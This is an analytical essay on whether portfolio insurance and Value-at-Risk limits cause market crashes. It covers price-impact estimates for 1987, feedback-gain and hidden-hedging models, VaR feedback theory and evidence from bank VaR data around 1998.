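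The last point is the weakest. Continued growth shows that the crash did not signal a recession, but investors can have good reasons to pay less for shares even when no recession is coming, such as the rise in bond yields that October. His figures on selling are consistent with the official reports, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the fall the selling caused.

Leland later came much closer to Jacobs's view. In *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a Foresight paper for the British government, he said that portfolio insurance sales could have produced the 20 percent fall without any substantial change in the economic outlook. He also disclosed that insurers had wanted to sell almost three times as much on 19 October as they did. His own firm's trader warned that placing all the required orders would send the futures market to zero, and someone advised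 the trader to hold back. Leland called this circumstantial evidence that the insurers were pushing prices down significantly. The trader's warning was a guess, but he made it at the time, with the orders in front of him, and his firm would have preferred it to be wrong.

### Predicting a fall from the size of the sale

Whether one share in 500 can move the market 20 percent is a question about price impact, and there is data on that from calmer times. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, took their estimate of price impact from more than 400,000 orders in American shares between 2001 and 2005. The orders came from portfolio transitions, in which an institution moves its money from one manager to another and a specialist firm trades the old holdings for the new ones. These orders are useful because the institution usually isn't reacting to that day's prices.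 (Kyle had worked on the staff of the 1987 task force.)

Their benchmark is a share with $40 million of trading a day and daily volatility of 2 percent. Selling 1 percent of a day's volume lowers its price by about 0.05 percent. It is difficult to extend this estimate to the whole stock market, which is far larger than any single share.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think a big market absorbs a given fraction of its daily volume less easily than a small one, contrary to what many traders assume. They measure time in "bets", meaning independent decisions to buy or sell a large amount. A new bet arrives about every four minutes in the benchmark share and about every second in the modern American market as a whole, so business in the whole market runs roughly 225 times faster. Each bet in the whole market is also a much smaller fraction of the day's volume. An order for 5 percent of daily volume is unremarkable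 in a single share, but in the whole market it is like selling 5 percent of the benchmark share's volume every day for 225 days.

In their formula, the effect of selling a given percentage of daily volume grows with the cube root of the market's dollar volume. It also grows with volatility. The calculation for 1987 goes as follows:

1. From 15 to 20 October insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares. Average daily volume in the two markets together was $20.6 billion, so they sold about 67 percent of a day's volume.
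2. In the benchmark share, that would lower the price by 67 × 0.05%, or about 3.3 percent.
3. After adjusting for inflation, the market's dollar volume was about 790 times the benchmark's. The cube root of 790 is about 9.2, which raises the estimate to roughly 31 percent.
4. Daily volatility was only 1.35 percent, and the adjustment for this multiplies the estimate by 0.59, leaving about 18 percent.
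5. The price falls in many small steps, each a percentage of a lower price than the last, so the total comes to about 17 percent.

They made the same calculation for four other episodes. The "conventional" column is based on the assumption that selling 1 percent of all shares lowers prices by 1 percent.

| Episode | Sales as % of a day's volume | Conventional prediction | Kyle and Obizhaeva's prediction | Actual fall |
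|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin selling, last week of October 1929 | 265% | 1.4% | 46.4% | 25% |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 32% |
| George Soros's futures sale, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 0.01% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 0.4% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Kyle and Obizhaeva explain each gap separately. In 1929 lenders called in loans from people who had bought shares with borrowed money. Banks and the New York Fed supplied credit that spread the forced sales over several weeks, and some investors had kept cash ready for a crash they expected. Traders' money was also split into separate pools for particular shares, so the market may have behaved more like many small markets than one large one. For October 1987, they think bad news and the breakdown of trading systems deepened the fall. *Stock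 Market Crashes* (1993), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explains the fall mainly by that breakdown, especially the stale share prices.

The sale on 22 October 1987 came from a fund run by the investor George Soros. The fund placed orders to sell 2,400 contracts at any price down to 200, when the previous close was 258. The price dropped to 200 and recovered within about two hours. Kyle and Obizhaeva blame the drop on how aggressively the fund placed the orders, and they suspect that news of the orders had leaked.

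Société Générale, a French bank, had to sell €50 billion of index futures that a trader named Jérôme Kerviel had bought without authorisation. The prediction is close to the actual figure, but the comparison is imperfect because the bank sold over three days and the actual figure covers only the fall to the first day's low. An emergency cut in American interest rates then lifted prices on the second day.

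The explanation for 2010 is the speed of the selling. The fund sold in 20 minutes what had taken five or six hours on earlier occasions, about 15 times as fast. In a related model, that speed makes the temporary price impact 15 times as large, but this gives a fall of about 9 percent, well above the actual 5 percent.

The formula clearly does better than the conventional rule, whose estimates are too low by a factor of at least 18 in every case. It is still not very accurate. It predicts nearly twice the actual fall in 1929 and about half of the one in 1987, and it is off by a factor of eight for the flash crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe their explanations of these gaps as speculative, and because they explain each crash differently, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method. They also chose episodes in which the size of a large sale became public after a crash,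 so an equally large sale that didn't lead to a crash would probably have been left out.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's highest estimate of the price decline caused by the insurers' selling in October 1987 is 16.8 percent. Measuring normal volume and volatility over longer periods reduces this to as little as 11.9 percent, and subtracting the insurers' purchases from their sales lowers the bottom of the range to 9.7 percent. By this method, the selling accounts for between 30 and 52 percent of the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva call that a dominant role, which is generous for the lower end of the range.

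The choice of formula matters more than any of this. Their formula assumes that doubling a sale doubles or nearly doubles its impact. Many studies of large orders find that impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the sale, and models based on that relationship predict a fall of no more than 2 percent for 1987. The average order in the transition data was about 4 percent of a day's volume, so those orders aren't direct evidence of the impact of selling 67 percent.

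The formula implies an elasticity of about 0.01 for the whole market, the number Leland and Rubinstein had offered as proof that the sales could not have caused the crash.

### Option prices before and after

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed traders and economists about how the Black–Scholes formula came into use. One of them was Mathew Gladstein, whose firm had arranged for Scholes and his colleague Robert Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in April 1973. That day, call options, which give the right to buy at a fixed price, cost 30 to 40 percent more than those theoretical prices. Gladstein told Scholes that the model was a joke. Scholes checked and said it was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money and set out to sell the overpriced options.

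Selling of this kind pushes prices towards the formula. Black also sold sheets of theoretical prices, and some traders quoted directly from them. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, are careful about how much of prices' later fit to the formula they credit to the model, but they think its use changed the market it described.

The formula can also be run backwards to calculate the volatility that would justify an option's price, which traders call implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same index with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever the price at which they let the owner buy or sell. In *An engine, not a camera* (2006), MacKenzie describes three periods: a poor fit in the first years, a good fit from about 1976 to the summer of 1987, and a lasting misfit since the crash. Index put options that pay out only after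 a large fall now have distinctly higher implied volatility than the rest. A put that pays only after a 20 percent drop might have an implied volatility of 30 percent a year, compared with 18 percent for one that pays after any drop from the current index level. Traders call this pattern the skew.

MacKenzie and Bamford call it counterperformativity when using a model makes its assumptions false, and the 1987 crash is their main example. The formula assumes that prices move in small steps and that extreme changes are very rare. Portfolio insurers traded on that assumption, and according to MacKenzie their selling helped cause a one-day fall of 29 percent in S&P 500 futures. At the previous month's volatility, that was a move of more than 20 standard deviations, which the model treats as practically impossible. Since then, traders have charged extra for protection against crashes.

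The skew is good evidence that the crash changed how traders price risk, but much weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because a crash that began with bad economic news would have changed their pricing in the same way. Demand for put options may also explain part of the skew. Rubinstein expected investors to switch from portfolio insurance to ordinary puts after 1987, and if many did, their buying would have raised the prices of the options that now look expensive. MacKenzie and Bamford call their causal history somewhat tentative.

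### Where the answers conflict

Shiller's findings seem to conflict with Kyle and Obizhaeva's mostly because they address different questions. The price-impact formula estimates how much portfolio insurers' sales moved prices, while Shiller asked how many of those sales would have happened without portfolio insurance. If half of them would have, the formula's highest estimate of what portfolio insurance itself added to the price decline drops from about 17 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the estimate is quite sensitive to it.

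The reply to Roll causes a more serious problem for the price-impact estimate. If American selling brought down Tokyo and London because world markets were closely linked, then buyers in Tokyo and London could also absorb some of that selling, and their trading belongs in the calculation. Kyle and Obizhaeva counted only American volume for 1987, although they pooled all the major European markets for Société Générale. Doubling the volume in their formula, with volatility unchanged, cuts the predicted fall from about 17 percent to 11. They acknowledge that where to draw a market's boundary is an open question.

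## Theory of how a rule safe for one user becomes unsafe for many

In 1987, falling prices led the insurers to sell, and their sales pushed prices down further. Price-impact estimates for that year leave out this loop because they treat the insurers' sales as a fixed amount. A simple model of the loop needs only two numbers.

### The feedback gain

Suppose the users of a rule together sell s billion dollars of shares for every 1 percent that prices fall, and each billion they sell lowers prices by λ percent. A 1 percent fall then leads to a further fall of g = s × λ percent, where g is the feedback gain.

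Take s = 2 and λ = 0.25, so that g is 0.5, and let bad news lower prices by 4 percent. The users sell $8 billion, which lowers prices another 2 percent. They then sell $4 billion more, which takes off another 1 percent, and so on. The rounds add up to:

4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8 percent

In general, a first fall of d ends at d ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is below one. The outcome depends heavily on how many people use the rule:

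| Adoption, compared with the example | s | Gain | Where a 4% fall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.2% |
| Half | 1 | 0.25 | 5.3% |
| The same | 2 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 1.5 times | 3 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 1.8 times | 3.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Double | 4 | 1 | no finite end |

The first tenth of the users adds only 0.2 percentage points to the fall. A group of the same size that joins when adoption is 1.7 times the level in the example adds 13 points. At twice the example's level, each round of selling is as large as the one before.

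The gain also equals the share of the final fall that comes from rule-driven selling, which is half in the example. Kyle and Obizhaeva attributed between 30 and 52 percent of the 1987 fall to the insurers, so by their method the gain was between 0.30 and 0.52. It would have been higher if the insurers had placed all their orders. By the weekend before the crash, a 10 percent fall required at least $12 billion of sales, or $1.2 billion for each 1 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva's highest estimate implies that each billion lowered prices by about 1.2 percent, which gives a gain of about 1.5. That fits the warning from the trader at Leland's firm that placing every order would send the futures market to zero. But the result depends nearly entirely on λ, the price impact, which is the number economists disagree about most. With the conventional estimate of λ, the same orders give a gain of about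 0.05.

The formula leaves out anyone who buys because prices are low. If bargain hunters spend $1 billion for each 1 percent fall, net sales per 1 percent fall in the example drop from $2 billion to $1 billion, and the initial 4 percent fall grows to 5.3 percent instead of 8. The formula also treats λ as fixed. If dealers withdraw and price impact doubles partway through the fall, the gain reaches one with no new users. Users also can't sell more than they own, so a real fall eventually stops even when the gain is above one.

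### Hedging that other traders cannot see

Investors who buy when prices fall are more likely to have cash ready if they know in advance that portfolio insurers will be selling. Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, built a theory of portfolio insurance on this point two months before the October 1987 crash.

In the Black–Scholes model, an option is redundant because a trader can copy it with shares and cash. *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023), an essay on models borrowed from physics, points out that insurance exists to transfer risk, so if hedging removed all the risk, there would be no reason to trade options. Grossman objected that an option's price also carries information, which is lost when investors copy the option instead of buying it.

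In one of Grossman's examples, an investor has $1,000 and wants to end up with at least $900. A share costs $10, and its price rises or falls 10 percent in each of two periods. With a real put option, the investor can buy about 97 shares, spend the remaining $28 on the put and never trade again. An investor who copies the put starts with 69 shares and keeps the rest in cash. If the price falls to $9, this investor has to sell half the shares, and if it rises to $11, the investor has to buy another 28. Both investors end up with the same amount of money. But demand for real puts raises their price today, so everyone can see that many people want protection, while nobody can see the copier's plan until the share price moves.

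Grossman's model has three dates:

1. Some fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance. "Market timers", meaning anyone who might buy shares during a temporary dip, decide how much money to keep available. If they put it into mortgages, say, they can't get it back quickly.
2. News arrives and the insurers trade. How far the price moves depends on how many insurers there are and how much money the market timers kept.
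3. The price returns to the level that the news justifies.

If the market timers know how many investors have insured, they keep enough money available to absorb most of the selling. If they don't know but real puts are trading, they can infer it from the price of puts. If they have neither source of information, they have to guess. In Grossman's example, nobody uses portfolio insurance half the time, and most investors use it the other half. The timers keep an average amount, which goes unused in the first case and is far too small in the second.

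A market in real puts wouldn't necessarily reduce the selling. Grossman recognized that whoever sells the puts may hedge by trading shares, just as a portfolio insurer does. In Krause's lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*, the put sellers' hedging causes the crash. The benefit of real puts comes from the signal from put prices, and only if someone with money responds to it.

Grossman thought the effects of portfolio insurance were tiny compared with what would happen if half of pension fund managers adopted it, and he did not claim that it had already made markets more volatile. He expected traders to work out the extent of adoption from the market's volatility, as long as adoption changed slowly. Adoption was growing fast in 1987, so traders may not have had time to do this.

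Ignorance of how much portfolio insurers still had to sell can't fully explain the crash, though, because many traders had a fair idea of the amount by the morning of 19 October. Grossman's model can partly account for this, since a weekend was too little time for investors to free money tied up in mortgages. But it doesn't explain why some of those who did have money available chose to sell before the insurers.

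### Mistaking a hedge for news

A buyer who sees a share price fall has to decide whether the shares have become cheap or are worth less. Gennotte and Leland built their model in *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (1990) around this decision, and concluded that a fairly small amount of hedging could cause a crash. Leland and Rubinstein had asked for this sort of model in 1988.

Ozsoylev (2007), in *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*, sets out a simplified version. One group of traders has private information about what a share will eventually pay. A second group sees only the price and tries to infer what the first group knows, but can't do so exactly because other people trade random amounts for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Hedgers follow a fixed rule of selling more as the price drops. The informed and uninformed traders both dislike risk, so they will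 hold more shares only if the price falls relative to what they expect the shares to pay.

Ozsoylev needs one condition to guarantee that the price moves smoothly. In the normal case, where good news raises prices, it amounts to this:

price drop needed to absorb one more share × extra shares that hedgers sell per unit of price drop < 1

This is the feedback gain again. When it reaches one, the price can jump.

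In Ozsoylev's version, everyone knows the hedgers' rule. Hidden hedging is more dangerous because uninformed traders mistake some of it for selling by people with bad news. Suppose buyers need a discount of 0.25 percent to absorb a $1 billion sale. If they know the sale is a hedge, the price falls 0.25 percent. If they don't know, and think that 80 percent of any unexplained fall reflects bad news, they see only a fifth of the fall as a discount. The price then has to fall 1.25 percent to attract the same buying.

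An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. A share index stands near 100. Hedgers sell $1.2 billion for each point that it falls from 95 to 85, roughly the rate that insurers' formulas called for in October 1987, and nothing outside that range. News gradually lowers the level that the index would reach without any hedging. When this level slips from 95 to 94.9:

- If traders know about the hedging, the gain is 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, and the index settles at about 94.86.
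- If the hedging is hidden, the gain is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The index can't settle anywhere between 95 and 85, so the hedgers sell all $12 billion and it ends up at 79.9.

If the news then reverses, the index does not recover, because the level without hedging would have to rise above 100 before the hedgers began to buy back their shares. Krause shows the same pattern with supply and demand curves, where a small piece of bad news causes the crash and only much better news can undo it.

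The 80 percent figure matters because if buyers attributed less than 70 percent of the fall to bad news, the gain would be below one and there would be no jump. The right figure for 1987 is hard to know, and some large buyers knew that the insurers were selling. Still, the theory answers Leland and Rubinstein's argument that the sales were too small to matter. Shareholders may be willing to buy a great deal at a discount, but only if they recognize that the lower price is a discount.

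Ozsoylev also shows that hedging can make large falls more common than large rises. He cites a count in which nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 between 1947 and the early 2000s were falls. This is only weak support for the hedging explanation, because a theory based on short-selling restrictions predicts the same imbalance.

### Mistaken purchases and the rise before the crash

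Portfolio insurers also buy as prices rise. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) argues that traders underestimated how much of this buying there was and took it as a sign of good news. Prices therefore rose too far, and fell when they learned how many of the buyers had been following a formula.

Suppose $1 billion of buying by well-informed investors would justify a 1 percent higher price. Traders see $10 billion of purchases and think insurers made only $1 billion of them, so they mark prices up 9 percent. If insurers actually made $5 billion of the purchases, prices should have risen only 5 percent. Prices will drop almost 4 percent when traders learn the true figure, even if no insurer sells anything that day.

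*An Equilibrium Model of the Crash* (Black, 1988) gives a related explanation in which the insurers' trades play a much smaller role. Black points out that everyone who buys after rises and sells after falls needs someone else to do the reverse. He thought investors in general had become more eager to take risks as they grew richer, and that their buying had pushed up prices and lowered the likely future returns on shares by more than they realized. On 19 October, the size of the insurers' orders helped to reveal how common this behaviour had become. Investors lowered their estimates of future returns, and prices fell until shares were attractive again. Nobody can observe expected returns directly, as Black acknowledged, so his theory is consistent with almost any path of prices.

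The theories predict different recoveries after a crash. In Grossman's model, prices recover once the selling ends and buyers have raised money. For Jacklin and colleagues and for Black, prices were too high before the crash, so there is no reason to expect a full recovery. In the hidden-hedging example, prices stay low until the news improves a lot. The Dow's quick but partial recovery fits a mixture of these theories better than any one of them.

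### Volatility as a fixed point

An ordinary borrowing limit that everyone knows about can produce a feedback loop even without hidden hedging. In lecture slides from 2025, Danielsson gives the example of a bank that owns 100 units of an asset worth $10 each. The bank has borrowed $800 and has $200 of its own capital, and its assets may not exceed five times its capital. If the price falls to $9, its assets are worth $900 and its capital is down to $100, so it has to sell $400 of assets to get back to the limit. If each $100 of sales lowers the price by 10 cents, the price keeps falling until it reaches about $8.49, by which time the bank has sold 57 units and the original 10 percent fall has grown to 15 percent.

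A Value-at-Risk limit makes volatility part of the feedback loop. *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2009) models a group of traders who all follow such limits and whose trading affects the volatility that the limits depend on. With a single risky asset, the model works as follows.

**Step 1.** The traders care only about expected profit, so they hold as much as their limits allow. If V is their total capital and VaR is α times volatility for each dollar they hold, this means:

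position = V ÷ (α × expected volatility)

**Step 2.** Passive investors take the other side of these trades. The number δ represents how many of them there are, and their willingness to trade shrinks with the square of volatility. Balancing the two groups' trades gives the price:

log of price = outside influences + (expected volatility × V) ÷ (αδ)

The last term is the amount by which the limit-bound traders push up the price.

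**Step 3.** When outside news raises the price, the traders make a profit and their capital grows. They buy more, which raises the price again. When the news is bad, they lose capital and sell. Actual volatility is therefore:

actual volatility = outside volatility + [V ÷ (α²δ)] × [expected volatility + V × (change in expected volatility per unit of capital)]

**Step 4.** In equilibrium, traders have no reason to revise their expectations, so the volatility they expect must equal actual volatility at every level of capital. Mathematicians call such an expectation a fixed point. If traders expected volatility of 50 percent and their trading on that belief produced 60 percent, 50 percent would not be a fixed point.

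If expected volatility did not change with capital, the equation would reduce to outside volatility ÷ (1 − g), where g = V ÷ (α²δ). This is the same formula as before, with a gain that depends on how large the limit-bound traders are compared with the passive investors. When a single small firm uses the rule, V is close to zero and actual volatility equals outside volatility.

The full solution is more complicated and contains an arbitrary constant, c. The table gives volatility for two values of c, calculated from Danielsson and colleagues' solution using the other values from their charts. Outside volatility is 40 percent a year throughout.

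| Total capital of limit-bound traders | Volatility with c = 0 | Volatility with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 59% | 70% |
| 6 | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 37% | 66% |
| 20 | 11% | 38% |
| 30 | 2% | 24% |

With very little capital, the traders are too small to matter. With a moderate amount, their gains and losses force them into trades that are large relative to the rest of the market, and volatility can almost double. With plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and make the market calmer than it would be without them. In the model, the danger of VaR limits therefore depends on traders' capital, and it arises when a large, well-capitalized group loses much of it. In the right-hand column, such a loss raises volatility from 24 to 75 percent with no change in the outside news.

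Both columns satisfy the equilibrium condition. The constant c represents how strongly traders expect volatility to respond to capital, and if they expect a strong response, they trade in a way that produces one. At a capital of 10, this expectation alone accounts for the difference between 37 and 66 percent volatility. In a later account, Danielsson and colleagues present the c = 0 solution as the only one, although their charts still use c = 10. So even within the theory, it is unclear how much of the extra volatility comes from self-confirming beliefs.

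Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop (2010), in *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics*, find that beliefs can cause a crash even when nobody has lost money. If traders must hold less when the future looks uncertain, today's price depends on how uncertain tomorrow's price is, and tomorrow's price depends in turn on how uncertain the next day's price is. Nothing outside this chain fixes these expectations, so traders can switch together from expecting low risk to expecting high risk, and the price drops at once. Bacchetta and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the autumn of 2008, when expected share volatility more than quadrupled after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, although mortgage losses had been building for at least a year. The theory's weakness is that it cannot predict when a panic will start, and almost any figure that traders watch could set one off.

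### How unrelated assets come to move together

If the same banks hold two otherwise unrelated assets in equal amounts, bad news about one can lower the price of the other. The news reduces the banks' capital, and their risk limits then force them to sell some of each.

How strongly the two become correlated can be worked out by comparing two portfolios. One holds both assets, and the other holds the first and shorts the second. The banks' capital rises and falls with the first portfolio, so feedback multiplies that portfolio's volatility by some number m. It has no effect on the second portfolio, because the banks' trades push both prices the same way by the same amount. From these two facts it follows that:

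correlation = (m² − 1) ÷ (m² + 1)

Without feedback, m is 1 and the correlation is zero. If feedback doubles the volatility of the combined portfolio, the correlation rises to 0.6. Each asset becomes 58 percent more volatile, but a bank that owns both faces twice the risk because diversification now protects it less. When banks have plenty of capital, m can be below 1, which makes the correlation negative. Danielsson and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of similar assets.

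A bank that looked at the businesses behind the two assets would correctly conclude that they were unrelated. It would have to know who else owned the assets to see the danger. If one group of banks held only the first asset and a separate group held only the second, this kind of correlation would not arise. Margin calls can strengthen the effect of shared ownership.

Volatility and correlation tend to rise together in real share prices, as the model predicts. But bad news about the whole economy would raise both even if no trader subject to the limits owned the shares, so this pattern is not strong evidence that the limits are responsible.

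### Testing a rule on data from before its adoption

Data from before a rule became popular can give an accurate estimate of outside volatility. But even a longer history from that period would contain no information about what happens when the rule's users all sell together, because they had not yet done so.

A trial with a few users is better, but only slightly. In the opening example, a tenth of full adoption turned a 4 percent fall into a 4.2 percent fall. That difference of 0.2 percentage points would be hard to detect among other price movements. Suppose the testers estimated the gain at 0.05, plus or minus 0.05. Multiplying by ten to predict full adoption would give a range from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning a fall without limit.

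Data from after adoption can mislead too. Danielsson simulates a trader who copies a put option over nine weeks and whose trades move the price. The market looks unusually calm for the first five weeks. The price stays between 96.8 and 100, whereas the same news would have moved it between 91 and 101 without the trader's influence. The price then drops to 90 in week six, 53 in week seven and 24 in week eight. Without the trader, it would never have gone below 80. The size of this crash depends on the price impact Danielsson chose, but a risk manager who measured volatility during the first five weeks would have had no warning of it.

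The capital table has the same problem. If c is 10 and traders have capital of 30, recent prices show volatility of 24 percent. If capital dropped to 6, volatility would rise to 75 percent. A limit based on the lower figure allows a position about three times as large as one based on the higher figure. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that ordinary risk models underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it during crises. They also doubt that data from past crises can solve this, since fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil occurred in about fifty years and each had its own causes.

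More accurate forecasts would not necessarily solve the problem. In Danielsson and colleagues' equilibrium, traders already predict volatility correctly at every level of capital, but their risk limits still force them to sell after losses, which makes the market more volatile. A firm could therefore find no errors when testing its risk model against perfect data and still contribute to a crash by following it.

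A better test would estimate the gain directly from the total holdings of everyone who uses the rule, the amount they would have to sell after a given fall, and the price impact of sales that large. A single firm doesn't have the first two figures. Grossman suggested that exchanges collect orders set to trigger at lower prices and publish the totals, which would have shown part of the amount users would have to sell.

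### Which assumptions the results depend on

The traders in the VaR model are always at their limits because they care only about expected profit. A real bank may stay below its limit. If half of the rule's users can absorb a loss without selling, s is half as large and so is the gain. This protection can run out during a long fall, as more firms reach their limits and join the selling, so a market may withstand several small shocks but not a larger one. Bank data are needed to determine whether banks actually operate close to their limits.

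The model also treats all traders bound by risk limits as a single group with one pool of capital, so they lose money at the same time and respond in the same way. Firms with different holdings, or with limits based on longer periods, would sell at different times, and some could buy what others had to sell. Using different software to calculate the same VaR would not help much, since firms with the same holdings would still have to sell together.

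More unconstrained buyers also reduce the gain, but they don't lower the peak in volatility. With c = 0 and capital of 4, doubling the number of passive investors lowers volatility from 59 to 51 percent, but the 59 percent peak moves to a higher level of capital. If the limit-bound traders also double in size, volatility returns to 59 percent. Like the rest of the model, this result assumes that the passive investors never change their strategy, whereas Grossman's market timers would keep more money available if they expected larger price swings.

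Danielsson and colleagues assume that passive investors' willingness to trade shrinks with the square of volatility, mainly because this makes the equations easier to solve. As a result, if expected volatility rises while capital stays the same, the price in step 2 goes up. Traders bound by a VaR limit do cut their positions, but the passive investors on the other side pull back even faster. This is the opposite of the usual account of VaR, in which higher volatility forces banks to sell and the price drops. The model's crashes come mostly from lost capital, so it is better evidence for the danger of shared losses than for the danger of shared volatility estimates.

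## Bank and margin data on Value-at-Risk

The theory of VaR-driven crashes assumes that banks operate close to their limits and own the same assets. Banks keep their positions secret, so economists have looked for both conditions in reported VaR, trading profits and balance sheets.

### How VaR became a regulation

Wall Street firms began using VaR models in the late 1980s, according to *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (Llacay and Peffer). At first, VaR was a simple way to tell senior managers how much risk the firm was taking. Firms later used it to set limits for traders and divide capital between trading units. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2005) cites yearly surveys of disclosures by banks and securities houses, in which the share of sampled firms reporting VaR information rose from 5 percent in 1993 to 98 percent in 2001.

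Regulation drove much of this growth. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, amended its capital rules in 1996 to cover trading losses. From January 1998 banks could choose between a standard formula and their own VaR model. Their own models usually produced a lower capital requirement, which made them popular. The committee fixed the main settings:

- Banks had to calculate VaR at 99% over ten trading days, and could do so by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten.
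- The model had to use at least a year of past prices.
- Capital had to cover at least three times the average VaR of the last 60 business days, or the previous day's VaR if that was higher. An extra charge covered risks specific to individual securities.

Leaving out the extra charge, a bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million would need:

Ten-day VaR = $10 million × √10 = $31.6 million

Capital = 3 × $31.6 million = about $95 million

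Supervisors also counted the days on which a bank lost more than its one-day VaR. If a bank had five or more such days in a year, they could raise its multiplier from three, to as much as four if it had ten or more.

Banks also had to manage their own trading using the same regulatory VaR they reported to the supervisor.

### Early warnings

Persaud argued in *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, an essay that won a finance industry prize in 2000, that a VaR-type limit would work well if one or two banks used it but would add to the danger if every bank did. He imagined a group of banks that all own Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the banks with the largest holdings over their limits, so they sell both assets. Those sales raise measured risk at banks with smaller holdings, which then have to sell as well.

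For evidence, he counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries since September 1992, defining a crash as a 10 percent fall in the real exchange rate over three months. About 70 percent happened in three years. The crises spread between countries that shared investors, such as Korea, Russia and Brazil, even when they traded little with each other. This supports the part of his argument about shared ownership. But he doesn't show that the investors had VaR limits, and an investor who has lost money in Korea may sell in Brazil even without such a limit.

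In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) objected to the Basel Committee's plan to rely more on banks' own models, including for loans. They worried about buyers as well as sellers, because the natural buyers when prices fall are less risk-averse firms, and a VaR limit can stop them from buying. In the simulations they cite, VaR regulation could cause the collapse of a market that would otherwise have survived.

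They also described the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen in two days in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and many tried to get out at once. In their account, the selling came from stop-loss orders and the unwinding of option hedges, so the episode is a good example of too many people making the same trade, but not specifically of VaR.

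Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". He presented this as a corollary to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship breaks down when policy relies on it. He blamed VaR limits for escalating the 1998 crisis, when volatility in some assets rose from 16 to 40 and banks all wanted to sell the same things.

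### The crisis of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was one of the most successful hedge funds of the 1990s, and many other investors copied its trades. When Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August 1998, investors sold assets that were hard to trade and bought the safest, most liquid ones, which widened the price gap between them. LTCM and its imitators lost heavily. Some of the imitators had to sell, which widened the gap further and increased everyone's losses, until the Federal Reserve organised a rescue of LTCM. Llacay and Peffer cite a 1999 report from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, in which every market participant interviewed described higher VaR forcing many investors to cut positions at the same time. The participants had seen the selling themselves, though traders who have lost money also have a reason to blame a risk limit. As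 a hedge fund, LTCM was not subject to the Basel rules.

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who had written a standard textbook on VaR, argues in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* that capital requirements under the Basel rules changed far too slowly to have caused the selling. Banks had to calculate VaR from at least a year of prices, so a few volatile days made little difference to it. Averaging VaR over 60 days slowed changes in the capital requirement further.

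The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose volatility doubles overnight and stays there for 20 trading days, while a bank keeps its positions unchanged:

| Measure | Rise after 20 days |
|---|---|
| One-day VaR, with most weight on recent days | 77% |
| One-day VaR, with equal weight on the last 250 days | 11% |
| Capital requirement, from the 60-day average of the 11% measure | 2% |

The first row uses the weights from J.P. Morgan's published RiskMetrics method. The Basel rules did not allow this method because it reduces the weight on older prices too quickly. A desk at its limit would have to cut its positions by 43 percent under RiskMetrics and by about 10 percent under the equally weighted method.

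The previous day's VaR would determine the capital requirement only if it jumped to more than 3.1 times its usual level. Jorion calculated that, with equal weights on the past year and no change in the bank's positions, this would take a one-day price move of 46.5 standard deviations. He also calculated that the capital requirement for a fixed holding of American shares in 1998 would have peaked at the end of November, after the crisis was over, even with the most responsive method. Banks already had more capital than they needed, and in 2003 market risk accounted for only about 2 percent of the total requirement at large American banks.

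Jorion's argument is a convincing defence of the capital rule, but much less so of VaR limits in general. A trading desk's limit applies to today's VaR, not a 60-day average. Investment banks and hedge funds were outside the Basel rules and could use faster-reacting models. By the same reasoning, the limits that regulators did not control were more dangerous.

### Did banks' VaR figures move together?

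*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. The banks' VaRs followed no common pattern, and the correlations between them were negative as often as positive, even from August to October 1998. Daily trading profits were positively but weakly correlated across banks, at 0.17 on average, and this figure roughly doubled for five-day profits.

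Jorion looked at a longer period and more banks, using quarterly reports from 11 American bank holding companies from 1998 to 2003. Together they accounted for more than 90 percent of the market risk capital that such companies reported at the start and end of the period. The average correlation between changes in their capital requirements was −0.033, practically zero, and only one of the 55 pairs had a correlation statistically different from zero. Between June and September 1998, the total requirement rose by just 4.5 percent.

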